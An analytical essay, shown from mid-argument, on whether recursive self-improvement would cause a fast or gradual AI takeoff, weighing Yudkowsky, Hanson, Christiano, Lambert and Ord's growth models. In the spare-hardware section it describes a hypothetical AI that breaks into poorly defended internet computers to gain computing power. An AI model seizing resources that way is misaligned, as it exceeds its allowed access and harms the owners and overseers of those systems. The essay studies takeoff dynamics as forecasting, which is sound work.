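Lenat's program EURISKO shows how recursive self-improvement can fail. The hardest conceptual part of Lenat's work was finding a notation in which the program's rules could modify themselves without usually breaking. EURISKO did revise its rules, for example from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". But it changed them either blindly or by simple procedures, and Yudkowsky thinks it stalled for lack of insight. If he is right, a system gains little from being able to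 edit its own rules unless it can already tell which edits are promising.

Yudkowsky also lists "magic", meaning methods that nobody today could imagine, just as the Victorians could not have imagined nanotechnology. A mind cleverer than ours might well find some, but we can't use them to estimate speed without knowing what they are.

### Faster thought

Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at about two billion steps a second. This 20-million-fold difference doesn't show how much faster a program could think, because one processor step accomplishes far less than a whole brain firing at once. Neuroscientists infer from the firing rate that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than about a hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain's billions of neurons make up for their slowness mostly by looking up stored answers,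 and that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person. A reader replied that the brain's parallel activity is real computation, but neither had measurements to settle the question.

An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a researcher would get through a year's thinking in under four days. But if a year-long project consisted of eleven months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments, the AI would still have to wait the month, so it would finish only about eleven times as fast. Making the chips faster is harder still. Turchin guesses that a young AI could become two to five times as fast this way before it ran into problems with heat.

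### Copies

A trained AI is a file, so anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of it. Carl Shulman's 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* makes a similar argument about brain emulations, which are simulations of particular people's brains. If its emulations ran fast enough, a project could copy its own engineers, and the copies would work on the project faster than any human could. Each copy would have the same mind as the original engineer, so this speedup doesn't require a better brain.

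Adding workers does not always speed up work proportionally. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of a job has to be done in sequence, ten copies of an AI finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, and a thousand copies 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, however many copies are added. Turchin expects the returns to copying to be roughly logarithmic, and notes that organizations grow in effectiveness more slowly than in size. Yudkowsky also doubts the value of sheer numbers, writing that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He expects far more from a single larger mind that can connect everything it has read.

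Copying can nevertheless form a feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes models in which AI already does research as well as people do and progress consists of making it cheaper to run. The amount of research labour L is then the available computing power C multiplied by the software's efficiency A. If the efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. The models borrow their central equation from economics:

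dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With L = CA and the hardware fixed, the speed of progress depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that power is 1.2 and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. If λ is still 0.5 but β is 0.7, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

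Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because no individual researcher gets cleverer. The new code makes the same search more efficient but doesn't change which improvements it finds or keeps. Explosive growth in a model therefore doesn't prove that the growth depends on an open meta level.

### Spare hardware

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it plans for itself. It appears to have stalled. It then rents a great deal of computing power, or breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet. He supposes that 10,000 times as much hardware makes the AI only ten times as fast, or about 1.8 times as fast for each tenfold increase in hardware. The changes then take five years instead of fifty.

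While chips improve but the right software is missing, the stock of machines that could run an AI keeps growing. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang. If the first AI with human-level ability needs a thousandth of the suitable machines, a thousand copies could soon be running. A late software breakthrough would therefore cause a sharper takeoff than an early one. Yudkowsky suggests that a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas brains grew about fivefold over five million years of human evolution.

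Once the spare machines are in use, more hardware has to come from factories. Turchin guesses that specialized chips could bring a 100- to 1,000-fold gain, but only after at least a month and with access to chip plants and money. Better software can get more out of the existing hardware, up to a limit. *Why AI may not foom* (2013) gives the example of a program at 25% of the best possible efficiency, which can double its efficiency only twice. The logic is sound, but nobody knows the corresponding percentage for AI, so the example doesn't show how much improvement is left.

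### Turning knowledge into code

An AI might be able to inspect the circuits that carry out a skill it has learned, which people can't do. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of an AI that has learned to tell dog breeds apart. It could trace how it does this, write the method as an efficient program, and use that program instead of general reasoning.

This changes the improver only if the skill is one the AI uses to find or judge improvements, such as spotting a flaw in an experiment. Turchin makes a similar distinction. He guesses that writing new subprograms might bring a tenfold gain but would not by itself make an AI recursive, and that rewriting its core could bring a hundredfold gain. He gives no measurements to support these figures.

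The gain also depends on how much of the research time the skill takes up. If spotting flaws takes a fifth of an AI's research time, even a routine that did it instantly would make the research only 1.25 times as fast.

### Will an advanced AI find itself easy to edit?

All of this assumes that an AI can modify itself more easily than people can modify their brains. In a comment on an online forum, Max Daniel worried that this assumption might rest on a bad inference from the fact that editing today's software is easier than brain surgery. He suspects that programs are easy to edit because they are simple compared with the minds of the people who write them. That simplicity made it possible to invent programming languages, which translate between what a programmer has in mind and what the machine does. At the physical level, rearranging a hard disk isn't obviously easier than rearranging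 a brain. An AI as complicated as a human mind might find its own workings as hard to understand as we find ours.

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made a related point in 2008. He expected an AI's mind to consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients, with only a little code. The code would already be close to optimal, and the coefficients would become more complicated faster than the AI's ability to understand them improved. The LessWrong entry on recursive self-improvement also allows that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. Deep learning produced systems of this kind, so the objection applies more strongly now than it did to the seed AI of the 2000s.

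The best reply is that an AI could produce a better system without understanding its own weights. It could alter its training program, which people wrote and which is far simpler than the trained system, and then train a successor. It could also copy itself, change something in each copy and keep whichever does best. People replying to Daniel made both points, and added that human equivalents such as education reform take decades to show results.

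Daniel accepted that copying and fast feedback would help, but thought that obscure inner workings or slow real-world tests might cancel the advantage. Trial and error also takes a lot of computing time when the gains are small. Turchin reports that confirming a 1% gain in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, about a day on a home computer. In his example, the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. Luck alone would typically move the number of wins by about 50 in a match of that length, so a convincing test would take several times as many games. Each trial takes far more computation than a game of chess if the change requires training a large model from scratch.

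The reply therefore supports self-improvement, but not Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that understands what every part of itself is for. An AI that makes changes and tests them can still improve quickly, but its speed depends on how many trials it can run. And if the rule for choosing among the copies never changes, part of its meta level remains protected.

### Which mechanisms need an open meta level

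| Mechanism | What it changes | Works with a protected meta level? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades | Which improvements are within reach | Yes | No valuable change nearby |
| Cycles | The resources available for the next round | Yes | A multiplication factor below 1 |
| Insight | The cost of solving a class of problems | Yes | Problems without shortcuts |
| Faster thought | Work done per day | Yes | Waiting for experiments |
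| Copies | Number of workers | Yes | Work that must be done in sequence |
| Spare hardware | Computing power available | Yes | No machines left to use |
| Knowledge turned into code | The cost of using a skill | Only for skills outside the improver | Workings too obscure to trace |
| Recursion proper | How the system finds and keeps improvements | No | Edits that lead to too few further edits |

Cascades, cycles and insights have all occurred in human history while the brain's design stayed the same. The historical growth of technology already includes their effects, so by themselves they aren't reasons to expect AI to depart from that growth. An AI might have more of them or have them sooner, but anyone who claims this needs a further reason, such as faster thought or a better improver.

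Faster thought and exact copies of a trained mind are new, and either could break the historical trend without self-editing. In the growth equation, a one-off gain in speed raises the constant k but does not change the exponent r. With r = 1 and k = 0.1 per month, capability doubles about every seven months. If everything in the process ran ten times as fast, capability would double about every three weeks, which is extremely fast by human standards but still exponential. Only a gain that keeps feeding back, like the extra copies in the models Ord describes, changes the exponent.

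Evidence about one mechanism is therefore of little use for judging the others. EURISKO's stall is weak evidence about what ten thousand copies of a capable researcher could do. Likewise, if laboratories sped up AI research tenfold by running more copies of their models, that would not show that the models had become better at improving themselves.

Turchin counts about 30 kinds of improvement, assumes that each only doubles an AI's power, and multiplies them to get a factor of more than a billion. He concludes that even without recursion an AI could become mildly superintelligent. But the total depends almost entirely on his assumption that the gains are independent. If only ten of them were, the factor would be about 1,000. If all 30 were independent but each brought a 20% gain instead of a doubling, it would be about 240. His evidence that gains multiply comes from chess programs, where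 the gains from extra processor cores and faster processors do multiply, but both are hardware improvements. Although his estimate leaves out the compounding of self-edits, it still counts changes to the AI's core, which a system with a protected meta level could not make.

Yudkowsky is right to discuss the mechanisms together, because one may set off another. He grants that acquiring more computers "isn't particularly recursive of itself". But each improvement to the AI's code would then run on 10,000 times as much hardware and might lead to more improvements, as extra uranium gives each neutron more chances to cause a fission. A slowly improving AI could cross the threshold without any change in its design.

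If the added hardware only makes the same cycle run faster, a factor of 0.9 stays at 0.9, and the AI makes the same ten improvements in less time before it stalls. The factor would rise, and could cross 1, only if more computing let the AI find improvements that it would otherwise have missed, for instance by testing ideas that previously needed too much computing to test. Yudkowsky does not estimate how many such ideas a stalled AI would have left to test.

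## The case for continued gradual growth

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, but he doubts this would happen inside one machine. He expects the growth to come from a very large number of small improvements by many groups that trade with and copy one another. In his book with Yudkowsky, he puts the chance that a single hand-coded AI will suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he takes Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

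### Why many small innovations make growth smooth

Hanson argues from the economics of innovation in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). A tractor has thousands of parts, and each can depend on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement to one part usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Further improvements to that part help less and less. Most gains also come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. Hanson infers that systems with more parts improve more smoothly, and that the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he finds no short-term acceleration attributable to a particular technology.

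By the same reasoning, only something that affects nearly every activity at once could change the growth rate. Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which makes up less than 10% of US output. Human labour matters far more, since wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that did most mental work as well as people do would therefore speed up growth a great deal, partly because building a machine takes much less time than raising and educating a worker. Hanson stresses that this forecast doesn't depend on how fast the machines get smarter, so on his account growth could accelerate enormously even if none of them ever redesigned itself.

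### The record of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for past changes of this size in 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The early figures are essentially population estimates, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found that three exponential curves, each taking over from the one before, matched the data with an average error of 1.7%. For comparison, he added the earlier growth of animal brains.

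| Growth mode | What doubles | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | World output | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The industrial figure is the rate that the fitted curve is still approaching. Output actually doubles about every 15 years, the figure Hanson uses in his IEEE Spectrum article. By that figure, industry brought a speedup of only about 60 times.

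Hanson also tried a hyperbola, a single curve that accelerates continually and becomes infinite at a fixed date. Its average error was 10%. The comparison somewhat favors the three-curve model, because that model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has far fewer. But the hyperbola was clearly a poor guide to the future, because it predicted infinite output in 2004.

Within each mode, the growth rate stayed roughly constant through countless inventions, including, by Hanson's count, writing and computers. His simplest explanation for the rare jumps is that a new mode can't start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A jump is more abrupt when the new activity competes with the old one than when the two support each other. In his fit, farming displaced foraging sharply, since both needed the same land and labour. Industry rose more gradually, because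 better farming freed workers for factories and better factories supplied farms. An AI economy might likewise grow gradually while it made human work more valuable, and abruptly once it replaced that work.

Hanson prefers this kind of evidence to a detailed story about how an AI might improve itself. In Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he warns that people who imagine a future event step by step forget how quickly errors accumulate. But when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

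### Hanson's test of the meta-level theory

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, a post from June 2008, Hanson used history to test Yudkowsky's claim that progress enters a faster epoch when a change reaches the meta level. He read the claim as ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. New optimization processes, such as natural selection and human brains with culture, matter most.
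2. Changes to how such a process works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, come next.
3. Object-level innovations that open the way to others matter least.

If this is right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

The fossil record doesn't show this clearly. Hanson lists five main dramatic events in it: the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago, followed by thread-like bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and many-celled animals. Perhaps two of these belong to the second rank and none to the first, and the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable than any of them. He acknowledges that fossils are too patchy for a firm conclusion.

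Hanson considers the human record a clearer test of the ranking. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry raised growth rates by similar factors, but the ranking implies that the first jump should be by far the largest. The causes of the jumps don't seem to fit the ranking either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thinks it more likely that farming began because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

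Hanson then asked Yudkowsky why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to speed up growth if past speedups had other causes. He added that an AI able to change its own meta level might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

### Yudkowsky's replies and what the test can show

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he listed major innovations. But in *Observing Optimization*, from November 2008, he objected to judging optimization by growth in numbers or output. Suppose a new kind of wolf needs 10% more food but hunts 20% better. It will displace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits stays the same, the wolf population will fall by about 9% even though evolution has produced a better hunter.

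Yudkowsky would instead measure the speed of adaptation, or how long a new trait takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expects that sexual reproduction shortened this time and let species maintain more genetic information, but he can't say whether it led to more species or fewer. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a rough fit, because he was asking whether a smooth takeoff was plausible, not predicting a doubling time.

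In *Life's Story Continues*, published the same day, Yudkowsky explained why meta-level changes are rare in nature. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. The rarity of such changes therefore doesn't show that they are weak or hard to find, and a designer who plans ahead could look for them directly. He also accepted that some object-level innovations have huge effects, because they make a rich new range of designs possible. Hanson agreed that the effect of an innovation depends on much more than how meta it is.

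Both of them had now rejected the strict ranking, but the test is weak evidence about what would happen if an AI could rewrite its whole meta level. The jumps to farming and industry show how much growth can change while the human brain stays much the same, so they don't measure how much a better brain would add. The only jump in the table that involves a new kind of brain is the one from animals to foragers. Its size comes from comparing brain growth with the growth of human output, which Hanson himself notes aren't directly comparable.

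Yudkowsky's defence also weakens some of his evidence, because if fossils and output are poor measures of optimization, he can't easily cite the faster epochs after sex and science as proof that meta-level changes speed things up. He also conceded that whether cells count as a meta-level innovation is "a matter of taste", which makes his theory hard to test against any historical record. Neither man's reading of history can settle the question, though Hanson's is at least based on a measured series.

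### Was Engelbart's laboratory already a self-improving loop?

Hanson also looked for human teams that had tried to improve their own means of improvement. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to build better tools, keep them to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

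Engelbart had a skilled team, and he understood years before most people how well computer tools could improve one another. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

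In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky uses figures to illustrate his claim that better tools leave most of the work of invention as hard as before. Suppose Engelbart expected that cutting and pasting text would make a writer 20% more productive. If he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on outside technology. If the team created only 1% of the progress it used, making its own work 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by 0.5%.

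Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved "recursive" for changes to our mental architecture, when many innovations open up new things for people to improve. Hanson is right that Engelbart's team was practising RSI, if the term is used in its wide sense. Yudkowsky's word "insufficiently" suggests that they really disagree about how strong the self-improvement loop was.

The strength of a self-improvement loop depends largely on how much of the development work the AI does itself. Suppose each improvement to an AI would lead to 1.5 more if the AI did all of the work. If it does only half, and its improvements don't help with the rest, each improvement leads to 0.75 more. A single improvement from outside then results in four in total, counting the first, before the process dies out. The process sustains itself only once the AI does more than two thirds of the work.

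Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He notes that people have long used computers to design better computers, but no company or country pulled far ahead, because each relied on chips, electricity and research from elsewhere. He expects a different result from an UberTool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

Hanson expects rivals to stay close even then, because information leaks. In his view, humans gained their vast lead over other animals mainly because their innovations could hardly spread to other species. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so those in front had much smaller leads. An AI project whose staff, suppliers and customers all talk to competitors is more like an industrial firm than a new species. But this comparison would be weaker if the project's most valuable discoveries were changes to an AI that outsiders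 never saw.

### Weaker self-improvers come first

AI is unlikely to go from doing almost none of the work of improving AI to doing all of it in one step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based his 2018 case for a slow takeoff on this idea. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself rapidly and without help, people will have AIs that do it slowly or with a lot of help, and will use them as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. Research and the economy will therefore have sped up before the first independent self-improver arrives, and that system will face competitors that have used slightly worse AI for some time. Christiano expects the gap between AI that raises economic growth to perhaps 50% a year and AI that raises it to 100% to last years rather than months.

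Christiano's definition of "slow" still allows very fast change. The definition requires world output to double over some four-year period before output first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with nearly 5% for Hanson's 15-year doubling. Christiano adds that AI would affect the world more, and earlier, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this is true only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the largest effects to come further from the present than people who expect a fast one do.

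Another difficulty is that AI could improve steadily without much visible effect on output. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3%.

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100 | |
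| 1 | 1 | 103 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 106 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 109 | 209 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 112 | 1,112 | 432% |

The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but total output begins its first one-year doubling soon after year 2, before completing a four-year doubling. By Christiano's measure, this is a fast takeoff. The example assumes that AI does not make the rest of the economy more productive. If early AI made other workers much more productive, total output would rise sooner. The post's writer doubts this effect would be large, because the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest, but says a large effect would make a slow takeoff likely.

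Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing about abilities than about output. It doesn't rule out a threshold, but it suggests what would happen after an AI crossed one. In the earlier example, increasing the AI's share of the work from 60% to 70% raises the number of further improvements per improvement from 0.9 to 1.05. After that, each batch is only 5% larger than the last, so the batches take about 14 rounds to double in size. That would take less than a day if each round lasted an hour, or three and a half years if each lasted three months.

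### A trained network has no readable source code

One reason to expect long rounds of self-improvement is that neural networks, unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, consist of weights rather than readable routines that can be found and replaced. To get a substantially better network, developers usually have to gather data, run experiments and train a new one, which can cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars.

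Such a cycle can still involve feedback, since a better model can help prepare the data and write the training code for the next. But if each training cycle takes three months and each new model is twice as capable as the last, capability grows sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but only exponential unless the cycles also keep getting shorter.

Defenders of RSI suggest that an AI could instead rewrite its training program, but sceptics doubt that the program leaves much room for improvement. Nobody knows how much it could be improved, partly because researchers have tried few alternatives to today's designs at full scale. Trying them is also expensive. One participant in an online discussion guessed that finding a good design would take several thousand training runs at a minimum of $2 million each, or billions of dollars in total. He counted this cost among the reasons to rule out a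 sudden takeoff, though cheaper computing would weaken this argument.

To find out which edits to a network's weights would help, an AI would have to run the network on examples and measure its errors, as training already does. Some people hope that an AI could learn to edit weights directly, much as programs have learned to predict how proteins fold, but it isn't obvious that any method would need much less computation than training.

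An AI could also become more capable without changing its weights, by building tools. People are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that solve them quickly. An AI that wrote such programs for its own research would be following Engelbart's plan as both toolmaker and user, and it wouldn't have to wait for a training run. But its weights would remain a protected part of its meta level, so the gains would be limited to what the existing network could design and use. The deep-learning objection is therefore strong against a takeoff within hours, but much weaker against one that takes a few years and several generations of models.

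### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, applies this view to current laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He agrees that models have become central to developing their successors and expects momentous social changes within a few years. But he thinks RSI leads to an explosion only if the models can keep producing better models, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and friction doesn't use up those gains. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

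One source of friction is that AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on test data. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and leading researchers also have to make many ideas work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

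Running more agents brings diminishing returns too. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people still have to direct them. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few could make good use of 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Laboratories also have to decide who gets scarce computing power. Lambert doubts that any would give AI models billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments without human involvement.

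Some of this friction is clearly temporary. Lambert says that coding assistants have already overturned earlier assumptions about how much work it takes to build a leading model, and Willison describes 2026 as the year coding agents took off inside OpenAI, including in its research team. An AI that could choose good experiments would also reduce the need for human direction. But progress would still be limited by how long training runs take and how many chips are available.

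Lambert's forecast of linear progress is more specific than his evidence supports. He doesn't say on what scale progress will be linear, and he doesn't measure the total friction. Linear progress would mean that greater ability doesn't speed up improvement, but Lambert agrees that better models speed up research. His forecast therefore holds only if friction cancels almost all of that benefit, and keeps doing so as models improve.

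His argument about human direction is more robust, but the limit it implies depends on how much of the work people must do. By Amdahl's law, unlimited AI help can make research at most ten times as fast if people must do a tenth of the work, but up to a hundred times as fast if their share falls to a hundredth.

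## The case for acceleration that meets limits

On a middle view, self-improvement could accelerate AI progress, perhaps enormously, until the cycles of improvement can't get any shorter. Growth would then continue at a steady, much faster rate and eventually level off. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. Ord accepts that feedback could produce growth faster than any exponential, but he argues that singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, is much harder to get than the usual equations suggest.

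### When does growth reach infinity?

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers of A. He replaces kA^r with a general function f(A), which gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

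t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero as A rises, since growth stops at any level where the speed reaches zero.

Super-exponential growth requires only that f(A) keeps growing faster than in proportion to A, so that the percentage growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed value. Ord's main example is f(A) = A log(A), which gives super-exponential growth but fails the blow-up condition. The table compares it with two familiar cases. Each system starts at A = 2, with the constant k chosen so that the first doubling takes a year.

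| Speed of improvement | 1 doubling | 10 doublings | 100 doublings | 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kA | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| kA log(A) | 1 year | 3.5 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |
| kA² | 1 year | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

In the middle row, capability squares every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Each doubling is quicker than the one before, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so capability is finite at every date.

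Ord thinks this equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, for instance because researchers learn a little from one another's work. He later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason. Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, but he preferred this equation because it never reaches infinity. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential and singular growth, and that the real process could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate work or ideas become scarcer.

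Whether a curve reaches infinity is also a poor guide to how fast it rises. Suppose one system follows dA/dt = A log(A) and another follows dA/dt = A^1.001, both starting at A = 2, with time in years. Only the second system's growth is singular, but it takes about 999 years to reach infinity. The first passes 10^3960 after nine and a half years. Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on what happens as A goes to infinity, while any real process stops following the equation somewhere before that. He hopes the categories will still be useful, as similar ones are in computer science, but says there is no guarantee.

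### Improvement comes in steps

A differential equation assumes that every bit of progress immediately speeds up further progress, but a half-finished training run does not help to design the next model. Ord compares self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a cycle of AI improvement may take months or years.

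Suppose a system with capability A gains A² in each cycle. If it starts at 1 and each cycle takes a year, its capability after each of the first five years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite at the end of the first year. It stays finite in the stepwise version because, by any given date, the system has completed a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount. The same reasoning applies however large the gains are, as long as every cycle takes at least some minimum time.

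This picture may seem too tidy, because laboratories don't wait for one improvement to finish before they start on the next. Several loops run at once, and new results arrive all the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers this case with a second model, in which improvement is continuous but takes effect only after a delay T:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If there is a fixed delay T between making an improvement and benefiting from it, growth can again be super-exponential but not singular. Over the next period of length T, the speed of improvement depends only on capability levels the system has already reached, all of which are finite. Capability is therefore still finite at the end of that period, and the same argument applies to the next one. The result requires only some minimum delay, so it holds even if AI systems don't come in distinct generations.

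### The singularity theorem

Ord's main result covers cycles whose length changes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive cycles take, and let each cycle add some amount to A. According to the theorem, growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The cycle times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition.

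Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many cycles before any given date, so its capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total, however many cycles the system completes. The two conditions together are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, a finite number of cycles is enough to pass any given level of capability. Those cycles all end before the date at which the cycle times reach their total, so capability passes every level before that date.

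Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other, which Ord illustrates with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. This case is not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. This case is singular, because the cycle times have a finite total.

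The theorem is correct, but a system that meets its conditions could be slower than one that doesn't over any period people care about. Starting from A = 1, the first system reaches a level about 620 digits long in its fourth cycle, after just over two months. By then the second has gained only about 2. Its level becomes infinite after about 100.6 months, but a month before that it has gained only about 460. Gaining that much takes some 10^200 cycles, and the last of them are far too short for any physical process.

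The theorem applies regardless of what does the improving. A program with a fixed search procedure could have singular growth if its products kept making its computers faster, while a program that rewrites all of itself might not. But the theorem does help distinguish two effects that self-editing might have. If an AI learns to choose better experiments, each cycle yields more, and growth may become super-exponential. For growth to become singular, the AI must also keep shortening the cycle without ever reaching a minimum length, for instance by finding methods that need less and less training time.

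The doubling time depends both on how long a cycle takes, which is the generation time, and on how much the cycle adds. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to three quarters and three eighths, and capability rises 32,768-fold in a year. The cycles haven't become any shorter, so growth is not singular, even though a graph of the doubling times looks as if capability will reach infinity after six months' worth of doublings. Ord therefore treats a doubling time that shrinks towards zero as a sign only of super-exponential growth.

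### Solomonoff's model and the effect of a floor

Ord takes his clearest example of shrinking cycles from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and Solomonoff supposed that AI programs could take over the work of maintaining that pace. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of the programs, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first takes 24 months, the second takes 12, the third six, and the total approaches 48 months. Yudkowsky's 2013 calculation about engineers running on their own chips has the same structure.

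Now suppose that no cycle can be shorter than some floor, because chips take time to make or training runs take time to finish. With a floor of one month, the first five cycles take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. The next table shows how long the process takes with different floors.

| Shortest possible cycle | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Eventual growth per year |
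|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no speedup) | 240 months | 480 months | 1.4-fold |
| 12 months | 132 months | 252 months | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 84 months | 144 months | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 51.5 months | 61.5 months | 4,096-fold |
| No floor | just under 48 months | just under 48 months | Infinite at month 48 |

The one-month floor removes the singularity but delays the first thousandfold gain by only about three and a half months. A 12-month floor delays it by seven years. The height of the floor therefore matters much more to how long a takeoff would last than whether a floor exists. Ord makes a strong case that cycles can't shrink to nothing, but he does not estimate how short they could become.

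Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the computers in such a model don't have to improve exponentially to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord reports that Moravec first noticed that a quadratic speedup is enough but a linear one is not. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, and the first cycle takes 24 months, the next three take 12, 8 and 6. Ten cycles take about 70 months and twenty about 86, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the first three cycles take 24, 6 and 2.7 months, and infinitely many take about 39.5 months in total. Moravec eventually located the dividing line just above n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on, the same pattern as in the blow-up condition.

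These models leave out most of what makes chips hard to improve. Ord points out that keeping computer speeds doubling has required more and more researchers and capital. Factories also need time to switch to a new manufacturing method, and chips face physical limits. Software might avoid some of these delays. Ord discusses a 2025 proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each AI finds ways to train and run its successor slightly faster. But none of the three expects such gains to continue forever, so training time would also reach a minimum.

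### Where the minimum cycle time comes from

Different parts of AI development have very different cycle times. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training phase of a model takes months, and rewriting a scaffold, the software around a model, can take seconds. AI might shorten each of these cycles considerably, but he expects each to run into steps that need some minimum time.

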